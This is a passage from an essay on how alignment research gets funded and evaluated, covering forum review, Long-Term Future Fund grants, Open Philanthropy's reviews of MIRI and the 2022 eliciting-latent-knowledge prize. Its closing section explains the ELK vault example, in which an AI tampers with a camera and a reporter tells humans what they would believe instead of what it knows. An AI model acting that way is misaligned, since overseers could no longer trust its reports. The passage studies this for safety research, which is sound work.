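Distrust from outsiders could also make formalism more attractive. According to Krueger, machine learning researchers who see LessWrong's unstated assumptions conclude that its users are overconfident amateurs. A theorem in a mainstream paper can win those researchers over, as Turner found with his NeurIPS paper. So even a community that avoids peer review may feel pressure to look rigorous when it wants outsiders to listen.

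The forums should be compared with peer review as it works in practice. Reviewers accepted the Adam paper with a false theorem in it, and Transformer reports that overworked academics increasingly hand their reviews to ChatGPT. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, observed that people have usually seen the big machine learning papers on Twitter before the conference, so popularity affects academic reputations too. The forums also let anyone read the criticism of a post, while many journals keep their reviews private. In a 2022 debate on *The role of academia in AI safety*, Steven Byrnes argued that academia suits some projects and people but not others, and opposed any general policy of defunding independent researchers in its favour.

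A conference, however, assigns reviewers to every paper it considers, so an unknown author can expect someone to look at the paper. On a forum, an author has to attract volunteers. *An Alignment Journal*, written by the founders of a journal for alignment research, argues that peer review is in short supply because reviewers get too little for doing it. The forums have the same problem, since someone who spends a week finding the error in a stranger's proof may receive only the karma from one comment.

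## Long-Term Future Fund grants to independent researchers

People who publish alignment research without a university post or an employer usually need a grant to support themselves. From 2017 to 2026, many of them applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled donations and made small grants for work on humanity's long-term prospects, in later years mostly on risks from AI. Its managers publicly explained many of their decisions, often at length. This section relies mainly on those explanations, nearly all of which concern successful applications.

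### Small grants, many applicants

The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average, according to EA Funds, the organisation that housed it. In August 2019 the fund announced 13 grants of between $10,000 and $75,080, with a median of $30,000 (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019). The stated total of $439,197 is $30,000 more than the sum of the listed grants. The recipients included a novelist, who got $13,500 for three months, and a mathematical researcher, who got $30,000 for about a year and a half.

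Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023. Many research grants in that period ran for three to twelve months, and the sums varied widely. One person got $15,000 for six months of alignment research and another got $70,000. Managers commonly offered newcomers about 70 per cent of what they could earn in industry. They hoped this would keep talented people from leaving for industry without attracting people who wanted an income with little supervision.

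The fund has since closed. Its successor launched on 11 August 2026, according to EA Forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The outgoing managers set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to start the new fund, which has full-time staff. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, a typical grant is between $10,000 and $150,000, and individuals can still apply at any time.

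### What a manager could check

The applications that the fund quoted in 2019 open with a one-sentence description of the project, followed by a plan, the applicant's background and what the money would allow them to do. Applicants could also name referees and ask the fund to keep a grant private. That year the managers listed every application in a shared spreadsheet, where each could vote and suggest a sum. Any manager could veto a grant.

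In mid-2023 the fund had nine managers, five of them guests. Split equally, the 90 monthly applications would have come to ten each. Spending a full working day on each application would have taken about half of a manager's working month, and most managers had other jobs. In a day, a manager may be able to question an applicant and call a referee, but can seldom check a difficult proof and decide whether its definitions fit real AI systems. One manager guessed that colleagues made explicit numerical estimates of a grant's value in only 5 to 20 per cent of cases.

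The Long-Term Future Fund deliberately chose part-time managers. Its last head, Caleb Parikh, wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that grantmakers rarely understand any area deeply without many years of earlier experience. This makes it hard for them to gain confidence in promising ideas that others overlook or look down on. The fund therefore relied on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work they were funding. These managers probably understood research better than a professional grantmaker would, but had less time to read about it.

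The fund gave Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to cover half of a stipend for two years of highly mathematical work on a theory of learning agents. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the application, wrote that he had engaged relatively little with the central work. He found it technically dense and had not met anyone who could explain it to him fairly simply. He relied on good references and on Kosoy's contributions to other online discussions, which suggested a deep understanding of the alignment problem. He expected the research to expose mistaken assumptions about how machine intelligence works, but warned readers that he was deferring to other people.

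This account suggests that formalism can affect a grant indirectly, though it gives no reason to doubt Kosoy's mathematics. A manager who cannot follow the equations has to ask someone who can, and the applicant's chances then depend on what that person values. A referee who checks whether the definitions fit the problem gives the manager useful advice, but if the referee only confirms that the applicant is good at mathematics, the manager may take this as an endorsement of the whole project.

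Difficult mathematics can also count against an applicant. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports that a similar small programme funded 42 of 654 applicants and turned down some good ideas because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth to feel comfortable supporting them. An unknown applicant with an unreadable proof and no referee may well be rejected for the same reason.

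### Why managers backed theoretical work

The 2019 grant for a year and a half of mathematics went to Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who planned to study self-reference with tools from category theory and related fields. Alex Zhu, the fund manager who recommended it, thought the research could help the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for mathematical work on alignment. MIRI had offered Gietelink Oldenziel an internship, and its researchers would comment on his progress. Zhu had also spoken to him in some depth and admired his research taste and clarity of thought.

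Zhu gave similar reasons for a $20,000 grant to Alexander Siegenfeld, a physics doctoral student who wanted better formalisms for describing complex systems at different scales. A MIRI researcher had recommended him, and others at MIRI would evaluate the paper he planned to write. For both grants, Zhu relied on the promise of the topic, his own conversations and the judgement of people at MIRI. He did not mention any theorem that either applicant had already proved.

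Habryka was most interested in conceptual clarification. He recommended $10,000 for Joar Skalse, an Oxford undergraduate who had co-written a paper on how a trained system might pursue a different objective from the one its developers trained it on. He called the paper's main formalism "clarifying rather than obscuring" and said the paper contained a great deal of insight for the amount of formalism it used.

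Some managers treated mathematical ability as a signal. One 2019 grant paid for a year of general study by a former medallist in mathematics competitions. Habryka wrote that success in such competitions was one of the best predictors available of whether someone would make progress on the core problems of AI safety. A medal is a costly signal in the sense of Spence's model. It has advantages over a theorem in a grant application, because the competition's judges have already checked the work and the applicant doesn't have to spend months of research time producing it. But it too is weak evidence of whether the applicant can choose a good problem. Managers seem to have judged this ability mostly from conversations and past writing.

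The fund did not require a polished plan either. In the later period it gave $167,480 to a team that wanted to extend a method for finding out whether a language model internally represents a statement as true. The manager, Thomas Larsen, noted that the application was not very specific and that no one on the team had an established research record. He called their ideas reasonable rather than amazing, but they had produced decent work in a mentoring programme and had strong references, including one from Wentworth.

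The fund's later support for Turner is stronger evidence against the idea that the fund rewarded formal presentation. Habryka recommended $220,000 for a year of research on how trained networks acquire values. He wrote that Turner's choice of directions had never excited him much, but that the results had been more interesting than he expected. He wanted to encourage people who showed him he had been partly wrong. He thought the power-seeking theorems had been worth proving, but regretted their overly academic and formal presentation because it had led readers to overestimate what they showed.

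### Public writing or private acquaintance?

After the 2019 announcement, a reader pointed out that most of the independent researchers in the two latest rounds had little or no visible online presence. The reader would rather have funded people who wrote good posts and comments about AI safety on LessWrong, such as Wentworth and several others they named. They wondered whether such people weren't applying, had weaker credentials, or were at a disadvantage because it is easier to get to know fund managers in person.

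Habryka, who ran LessWrong, replied that he was most excited about exactly these people but that few of them applied. Some of the other grants had come about because Zhu networked a lot. Of the four grants Zhu wrote up in 2019, one went to a friend, one to a housemate, and one to a company whose chief executive was a friend and former housemate. He disclosed all three connections, and Habryka added his own assessment of the housemate.

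One person on the reader's list also answered. He had applied once, without much effort, and the fund had turned him down. He now planned to apply seriously, but he had no referees because he didn't know many researchers. He posted online partly because it was one of the best ways to get feedback. He was also sceptical of people who received money for private research and published nothing, unless they had done good work before.

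Jan Kulveit, another participant, defended private acquaintance. He said that most alignment researchers posted little or nothing on LessWrong, and that people one met at private research retreats were better on average than those who posted on the site. He also suspected that Habryka, if anything, favoured people who took part in LessWrong.

Habryka's grant to David Manheim supports that suspicion. Habryka was not excited about the specific proposal, but he trusted Manheim's judgement and valued his habit of explaining his thinking in public. He wrote that he probably would not have recommended the grant without that public record.

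Public writing gives someone without credentials a way in that doesn't require an introduction, but it exposes them to the uncertainties of forum voting. In conversation, a manager can interrupt to ask what a definition is for, which is a good test for unnecessary formalism, but the applicant has to get the conversation first. Wentworth, at least, did not remain overlooked. EA Funds' *December 2021* (2021) lists $50,000 for his alignment research, which the fund recommended to a private donor.

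### Writing to please a funder

The managers knew that applicants might tell them what they wanted to hear. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $23,000 to a productivity coach who had published about 60 client testimonials, none of which contained anything negative. Habryka inferred that the coach had probably been trying directly to win a grant, and he gave the testimonials little weight. He preferred the approach of another applicant, who had asked people to send the fund their opinions anonymously.

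He made the same point about legible output more generally. Once a measure brings rewards such as money or prestige, people will learn to game it. They don't have to do this consciously, because people who happen to produce what the measure rewards are more likely to get funding and stay in the field. He still wanted organisations to be somewhat legible, because evidence that persuades people with different viewpoints is a useful check on whether the work is having any effect.

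In a note at the end of the 2019 report, Habryka applied this to mathematics. He believed many technical fields in academia strongly reward authors for using a lot of mathematics and being hard to understand. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who complained about grant committees that are still impressed by serious-looking equations. Yudkowsky expected techniques useful for building a safe AI to have very simple cores, which a reviewer might think anyone could have invented. Habryka objected to researchers who shape an idea to fit an impressive format, but he saw nothing wrong with newcomers trying out the few formalisms they knew.

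An applicant who read this would have had good reason to leave out unnecessary equations. But Habryka gave no figures, and he was only one of the managers. His preferences could also lead applicants to try to please him in new ways, such as by writing LessWrong posts in the style he admired. He seems to have anticipated this, because he wrote that he wasn't sure he wanted people to optimise too much for what excited him.

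### Twelve months and two tasks

Even an applicant who never exaggerates may change what they work on to get the next grant. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of this problem. In the model, a worker divides effort between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. Pay that depends on the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. One of their examples was that paying teachers according to test scores might leave less time for encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

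Their result is simple when there are two tasks, the employer can measure only one, and the worker's dislike of risk is small enough to ignore. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. Let d be the amount of unmeasured effort that the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. The best bonus for a unit of measured effort is then:

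bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

If both tasks are worth 10 and each extra hour on the measured task takes half an hour from the other, the best bonus is 5. If each extra hour takes a full hour from the other task, the best bonus is zero, even though the measured task is valuable and easy to count.

Suppose a researcher has a twelve-month grant to divide between producing countable output, such as papers, and finding the right problem. Each is useless without the other, so let the value of the research be the months spent on one multiplied by the months spent on the other. The funder decides whether to renew the grant based only on output, and each month spent on output adds one-twelfth to the chance of renewal. The researcher cares about the value of the research but also values a renewal at 72, twice the value of the best possible year of research.

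| Months on output | Months on finding the problem | Value of the research | Chance of renewal | Research plus expected value of renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 50% | 36 + 36 = 72 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 75% | 27 + 54 = 81 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 + 72 = 72 |

The researcher does best by spending nine months on output, which reduces the value of the research by a quarter. If a renewal were worth 144 to the researcher, they would spend all twelve months on output and the research would be worthless. If the chance of renewal did not depend on output, they would spend six months on each task. This agrees with the formula, in which the best bonus for output is zero because, at six months each, a little more effort on either task is worth the same and every month spent on one is taken from the other.

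The example depends on the researcher caring about the work. Someone who cared only about the money would do nothing if renewal didn't depend on output, so a funder who ignores output has to be good at choosing people.

The fund's managers did not follow the renewal rule in the example. Habryka paid attention to judgement and taste, and in 2019 he recommended another grant to a research camp despite having seen little evidence of how its earlier sessions had gone. But researchers may still feel the pressure. In a late 2024 LessWrong discussion, one researcher said they were much happier after they stopped grinding out papers, and that they would have stopped sooner if short grants had not made visible progress important. In the same discussion, a defender of MATS, a mentoring programme for new alignment researchers, regretted that its graduates had to write competitive applications to the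 fund so early in their careers, while facing six-month grant deadlines.

### Does countable output mean theorems?

Holmström and Milgrom's model does not single out mathematics. If a funder counts papers, researchers will produce whichever kind they can finish fastest. If someone needs four months to write a paper with a theorem and three to write one with an experiment, counting papers favours experiments. The opposite could easily be true for a mathematician who has never trained a neural network.

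However, the model predicts some pressure towards formalism among theorists, because a complete proof about a doubtful definition is easier to count than several months spent finding a better definition. This fits Wentworth's complaint about academia.

The fund's list of grants shows little sign of a preference for theorems. None of the one-line descriptions it gave for most of its grants from the first half of 2022 mentions a proof or a theorem. They more often concern machine learning, training for new researchers, AI policy or biosecurity. This is weak evidence, because a short description can leave out the mathematics and the list doesn't include rejected applications. If hardly any theorists applied, the list could look much the same even if the managers had funded all of them.

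In December 2024, Wentworth argued that alignment research had come to reward work on tractable problems over work on the hard ones that human survival may depend on. He compared most of the field to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is.

Wentworth's explanation resembles the several-tasks model, except that funders change the field by deciding who stays in it. He imagined two newcomers. One spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, realises she is making no progress and leaves for policy work. The other works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces tangible results, and funders keep supporting him. Wentworth thinks this work does nothing to solve the likely bottlenecks in alignment, but a funder can measure its output much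 more easily than its effect on humanity's survival.

He added that many people flinch from hard problems as soon as they see no way to begin, then find reasons to work on easier ones. He blamed recruitment through student clubs and wanted the field to attract people with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist. He admitted that he was being unfair to these people and speculating about their thinking.

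Wentworth's essay contains no data on grants, and the two newcomers it describes are invented. One reader who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety agreed that the vast majority worked on comfortable, tractable things. A MATS organiser disputed the essay's account of recruitment, saying only about 20 per cent of participants in the four most recent programmes had been undergraduates. That weakens Wentworth's explanation, but it doesn't show that these participants were working on the right problems.

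A more serious objection came from a reader who compared alignment with the development of language models. Sceptics had long dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching rather than progress towards real understanding, and many academics had little interest in GPT-2, an early language model, when it came out. The reader argued that work that seems to avoid the central problem can turn out to be the way to solve it. Wentworth accepted that progress on a hard problem may not look like a direct attack on it, but said he was complaining less about the amount of poor work than about how often it becomes popular. He made an exception for interpretability, which is largely experimental. He thought most of it was poor, but that the field was under less unhealthy pressure and might solve the core problems if it had about ten times as long as he expected it to have.

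Another critic argued that researchers who devote themselves to a hard problem can waste just as much time as those who avoid it. The critic reasoned that most theorists must be wrong about which problems are central, since they disagree, and that one who refuses to switch may spend years on a doomed approach. Turner also thought he had worked on power-seeking too long. A reader who had not given up on debate said Wentworth was much too confident in writing it off, because theoretical worst-case arguments had not ruled out a workable combination of imperfect methods.

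None of these replies helps a funder decide whom to support. One participant pointed out that when good work can go for years without results that outsiders understand, funders struggle to choose whom to fund and to persuade others to contribute. A theorist making slow progress and one who is stuck may send the same progress report. Funding only visible results will exclude some good theorists who work slowly, but a fund manager who ignores results has to rely on referees, conversation and trust.

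### Legible and illegible problems

In 2025 Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, divided AI safety problems into legible and illegible ones. Company leaders and policymakers can understand legible problems, so they are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while those problems remain unsolved. They may allow a release despite illegible problems, which are obscure or fall in a common blind spot. Dai argued that work on highly legible problems could do harm, since solving them might bring forward the release of a system that still has illegible ones.

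Funders and researchers may also neglect illegible problems because they fail to see them. Dai thought making such a problem legible was almost as valuable as solving it. Formalism could help, since a definition or a theorem might turn a vague worry into something a sceptical engineer can examine, as Turner's papers did for some machine learning researchers. But a legible output doesn't always make the underlying problem legible. A proof can win its author a second grant without helping policymakers understand the problem.

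Several readers doubted the premise that leaders would wait until the problems they already understand are solved. If competition leads companies to release systems with well-known faults, fixing those faults is less likely to hasten a release and more likely to make it safer. Dai also acknowledged a counterargument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano that work on current models may build the knowledge and skills researchers need for less legible problems, such as aligning systems far more capable than today's.

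## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, which had far more money than the Long-Term Future Fund, tried to check the mathematics of one applicant, MIRI, and to judge whether it mattered. Open Philanthropy published its reasoning and many of the reviews, and MIRI published its replies, so the record is unusually full, although it covers only that organisation.

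MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute and turned mainly to technical research in 2013. Soares and Fallenstein divided MIRI's agenda into three parts in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. "Highly reliable agent designs" covers how an ideal agent should model a realistic world, make decisions, handle uncertainty about mathematics and reason about agents more capable than itself. The other two cover tolerating design errors and specifying what people value. All five results that Open Philanthropy examined were about highly reliable agent designs.

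### Uncertainty about a digit of π

Four of the five concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a mathematical statement that a reasoner has not had time to work out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains it with a computer whose output you cannot predict. If the output depends on a coin toss you did not see, you have to look at the coin. But if the computer is working out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even, you could calculate the answer without observing anything.

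Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow doubt about the digit. One of its rules is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is 7", because in logic every statement implies any true statement. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is 7, even though somebody who hasn't done the calculation would sensibly put the chance at 10 per cent.

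A good theory should let a reasoner respect logical relationships, so that the probabilities of the digit being 7 and being 8 never add up to more than 1. It should also let the reasoner learn from patterns, such as the fact that about a tenth of the earlier digits were 7s. MIRI's paper "Inductive Coherence" gave an algorithm for the first task, and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gave one for the second. The simple methods for each did not work together. Logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up when the review began, did both.

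Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose a reasoner keeps pricing "this digit is 7" at 30 cents for one digit after another. A trader can keep selling these shares and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents a share. Or suppose it prices "this digit is 7" and "this digit is 8" at 60 cents each. A trader who sells one of each collects $1.20 and will owe at most $1. Roughly, a reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy and a limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits from it, so a logical inductor cannot keep making either mistake forever.

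Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets this condition and proved that the condition implies many desirable properties. They called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

### Different questions for different reviewers

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. It preferred work by newer staff, because a larger grant would pay for more new staff, and it wanted to avoid older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors. The others were Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two advisors read each of the four written papers, and Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI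 had asked for confidentiality about logical induction, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the officer in charge of grants on AI risk, reviewed it, after an in-person presentation.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. At the end, the advisors met for a day with Dewey and the two other staff members most involved in the decision.

The outside reviewers and the advisors filled in different forms, which appear in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). Outside reviewers judged a paper's novelty, technical quality and clarity, and estimated how long someone else would need to get similar results. They also judged its significance for the theory of reasoning when time for deduction is limited, but nobody asked them whether the paper would reduce the risk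 from AI.

The advisors' form made comments on novelty and difficulty optional and marked significance for safety as the most important part. It had advisors judge whether the obstacle MIRI hoped to overcome was real and then, assuming it was, how much the paper did to overcome it. These questions separated a linking assumption from the result that depended on it, so an advisor could admire the result and still reject the assumption.

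### What the reviewers found

One advisor did that with "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar. The paper is about software that replaces itself with a new version only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. Gödel's theorems limit what a logical system can prove about itself, which makes trust based on such a proof hard to justify. Fallenstein and Kumar built a tool that supports a chain of these checks of any chosen length, though longer chains require a stronger mathematical assumption.

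The outside reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start a project like Fallenstein and Kumar's immediately, but noted that the two had not tried the tool on any actual self-updating program. One advisor thought the paper was the most impressive they knew of from MIRI, yet rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research because they expected AI systems to rely on rules of thumb and not to reason mainly by proving theorems. The other advisor had similar doubts but considered the paper about as promising as other safety proposals. If each reader had given only an overall score, Open Philanthropy could not have told how much the score reflected the difficulty of the work.

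The reviews of "Asymptotic Convergence" were harsher. One outside reviewer found several problems in the proof of a lemma on which the main theorem depended, but suspected that MIRI could fix them. MIRI wrote on its website that the algorithm "eventually assigns the 'right' probabilities" to every predictable subsequence of observations. The same reviewer wrote that this sounded impressive but doubted that it was a correct reading of the theorem. The theorem assumed that the algorithm could already consult an ideal predictor, and it allowed unlimited computation even though the paper was about reasoners with limited computation.

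Such a check involves much more than verifying the algebra, and specialists can get it wrong. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) accepted that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications. But he replied that a simpler standard method the reviewer had recommended fails on an example in the paper that MIRI had designed to show this. The reviewers also disagreed about how difficult the results were. One thought an expert could reproduce them in a couple of weeks and write them up properly in a month or two, while the other thought a competent graduate student could derive the main ones in a day or two. Soares later wrote that the proof had taken less than a week.

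One outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" thought its theorems seemed correct but saw little use for them. The algorithm's running time grows as an exponential of an exponential, and someone who stops it early cannot tell how close its answer is to the final one. An advisor added that a system could meet the paper's standard and still treat an unproved statement as certain, as long as it would correct the mistake after more computation. The advisor also thought it "very possible" that they had misjudged the result.

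Open Philanthropy found the work technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive, with the Fallenstein and Kumar paper as a notable exception. Its advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would do substantially more. They generally did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

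### The grant and the cost of deciding on it

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, and said there was a case for any annual amount from nothing to $1.5 million. Most of its reasons for making a grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail when few others were working on it, it brought technical people into the field, it was starting a second agenda closer to machine learning, and its staff had put a lot of time into the review. Open Philanthropy was also unsure of its assessment, partly because Christiano, who had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisors, tended to be the most optimistic.

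Dewey's study took about 100 hours, and an eight-hour meeting of seven people took another 56. Dewey, the advisors and the outside reviewers wrote about 17 reviews. If each review took ten hours, the total was 326 hours, or about $33,000 at $100 an hour. That is between 6 and 7 per cent of the grant, but about three-quarters of an average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. The estimate leaves out MIRI staff time and most of the conversations between the two organisations, so the true cost could easily be several times higher.

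Even a $100,000 review would be a modest expense when deciding between $500,000 and $3 million, provided that it gave Open Philanthropy reliable information. MIRI had warned beforehand that the information might be unreliable.

### A prediction that reviewers would be unimpressed

Before the reviews, MIRI told Open Philanthropy that readers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be so whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, an unfavourable review is only weak evidence against such progress. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that MIRI has made real progress, and that reviewers would be unimpressed 80 per cent of the time if it had and 95 per cent of the time if it had not. After a bad review, the donor should lower the estimate only to about 46 per cent. If reviewers would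 recognise real progress half the time, the donor should lower it to about 34 per cent.

Soares had also given numerical forecasts for each paper, so readers can check how well he understood the reviewers. The last row is for a paper that Open Philanthropy decided not to review.

| Paper | Soares's chance that outside reviewers would call it good | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" | 10% | Impressed its outside reviewer |
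| "Optimal Predictors" | 25% | Very mixed reviews |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% | Little enthusiasm |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 8% | Little enthusiasm, and gaps in the proof |
| "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem" | 40% or more | No review |

MIRI (2016) described the reviews as generally negative and mostly in line with these low-confidence predictions. But Soares had written that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws, and one reviewer reported important problems. The Fallenstein and Kumar paper also did better than he expected, although it was highly specialised and contained little about AI. Its outside reviewer recognised good work on an unfamiliar project, so the less favourable reviews of the other papers are hard to attribute entirely to MIRI's outsider status.

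A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the appeal to misunderstanding made matters worse. In the critic's view, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI about as fair a hearing as it could expect, and two of the people involved had worked with MIRI before. If they could not see the value of the research, the critic doubted that the wider AI community would. This is a good point, because an organisation that explains every bad review as a misunderstanding gives donors no way to find out that its research is poor.

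MIRI's more specific objections are stronger. Soares regarded "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" as one result, and thought neither was particularly compelling alone. He found it interesting that the obvious algorithms for their two tasks were incompatible. Open Philanthropy assigned the papers to reviewers separately and asked outside reviewers how hard each result would be to derive. A reviewer could correctly answer that the proof was easy without considering how hard it had been to find the right pair of questions. MIRI later said the two papers had led directly to logical induction.

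The sample also left out MIRI's best attempt to write for academics. A leading conference had accepted the grain of truth paper, which answers a question in game theory about whether players can all give some probability to what the others will actually do. MIRI submitted it for the review, and Soares thought reviewers would find it a fair bit more impressive than two of the papers they read. He said Open Philanthropy had left it out because it did not meet other criteria. These may have included the rule about Christiano, who had co-written an earlier paper on the same method. The comparison with a graduate student is therefore based on a selection of MIRI's work that probably understates how well MIRI could do by academic standards. Including the paper would not have helped the advisors much in judging whether the agenda was relevant to AI risk.

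### Dewey's critique

In 2017 Dewey published an assessment of the research on highly reliable agent design. He put the chance that a mature version of it would significantly help people build aligned AI systems at about 10 per cent. He had found no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone design or repair a real one. He also thought that training systems to reason in ways people approve of was more promising, and that it might leave little for MIRI's theory to add. He still favoured supporting the work at about its current scale, because few other funders would and he thought a 10 per cent chance of being very useful justified some support.

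Dewey also counted the research's lack of many champions among AI researchers against it. MIRI's unusual style could have put them off, but he noted that the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately. He admitted that he did not apply the same reasoning to MIRI's work on decision theory. He was fairly sure that work was a significant advance in philosophy, and he blamed poor communication for how few philosophers had taken it up. He treated the two cases differently because a few philosophers who had seriously studied the decision theory thought well of it, and he knew of nothing comparable among AI researchers.

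A commenter objected that all four advisors either had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, so they might share a blind spot. Another replied that Christiano had started out pursuing MIRI's approach and probably knew its work better than anyone outside the organisation. The first commenter listed several other outsiders who knew the work well, most of whom contributed to a forum for such research. These reviewers would have needed less explanation, but many of them had presumably chosen the subject because they already thought it important. A funder can avoid this bias when assessing technical quality by asking specialists who have no stake in the agenda, but there may be no such people to ask about its relevance.

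### One enthusiastic reviewer

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) explains that the annual $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, and that the grant depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half elsewhere. The critic on the forum had bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable, and paid after losing the bet.

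Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. First, it had made several other grants in the field, so it worried less that a large sum would look like a strong endorsement of MIRI's approach. Second, it had received a very positive review of logical induction from an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety, and it had never before found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. On balance, its advisors' arguments still left it sceptical of the research, but the case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" had become more robust.

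One favourable opinion can reasonably count for a lot when the research is a long shot, but how much depends on how many people the funder has asked. Suppose a funder thinks a programme has a 10 per cent chance of being very valuable, and that each expert has a 20 per cent chance of being enthusiastic if it is and a 2 per cent chance if it is not. If the funder asks one expert, who is enthusiastic, its estimate should rise to about 53 per cent. If it asks ten and exactly one is enthusiastic, its estimate should rise only to about 15 per cent. Open Philanthropy had already consulted a dozen people about MIRI, but nearly all of them had read other papers, so its position was somewhere between these cases.

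It is unclear whether the larger grant rewarded impressiveness, because Open Philanthropy did not say whether the reviewer was excited by the mathematics or by its likely use in making AI safe. It did present the review as resolving an earlier difficulty in judging technical quality. Technical admiration had not been enough in 2016, since the advisor most impressed by the Fallenstein and Kumar paper still gave it a low rating for safety. In 2017 a strong theorem and an eminent admirer helped MIRI get two and a half times as much money a year, although the advisors' doubts about relevance remained. Other researchers could reasonably infer that winning over one famous person is worth more than answering those doubts. The theorem did have substance, however. MIRI already had it before the first grant, and *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel"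 of the literature on logical uncertainty. This praise supports the reviewer's view of the theorem's quality but does not show whether it will make AI systems safer.

Asking how hard the results were to derive also rewards impressiveness to some extent. Yudkowsky had warned about this in an email before the reviews, saying that a MIRI solution that looks hard shows where its researchers are "flailing around" in a subject that still confuses them. On that view, an easy proof could be a good sign. But Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to pay for several more researchers, so it had good reason to ask how able the recent recruits were, and the difficulty of the results is some evidence of that.

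Later grants depended even less on a fresh judgement of the research. In 2016 Open Philanthropy said that in two or three years it would be unlikely to keep renewing its support without a stronger case that the research was valuable. In 2019 it gave a further $2.65 million over two years, and in 2020 it gave $7.7 million. Both times it said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements.

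## The 2022 prize for eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, one of the advisors in Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI, later led a small research organisation, the Alignment Research Center. In January and February 2022 it offered prize money for ideas, without requiring a theorem or an experiment. Entrants described a way of training an AI system to report what it knows, and the judges tried to think of a situation in which the training would fail. The evidence on how well this worked comes from the organisers' accounts and entrants' remarks, and nobody compared it with another way of awarding the money.

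Holden Karnofsky, a member of the centre's board, explained the appeal of this approach in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (Karnofsky, 2022). He worried that alignment theorists have no natural way to find out whether an insight matters, so they can easily spend years making "fake progress". If they drop an idea as soon as anyone can think of a way for it to fail, they at least get frequent answers. He also wrote that the contest existed mostly to find people the centre might hire.

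### The diamond and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system operates the vault's defences to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what a camera would show after a possible series of actions. The system then carries out actions that lead to footage people would like to see. Many of these plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and some produce good footage by tampering with the camera, for example by putting a picture of the diamond in front of it.

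To predict that footage correctly, the predictor must have taken the picture into account, so its internal calculations contain information that isn't on the screen. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, which uses these calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in harder ones.

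This training could produce either of two kinds of reporter. A direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
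| A robber takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
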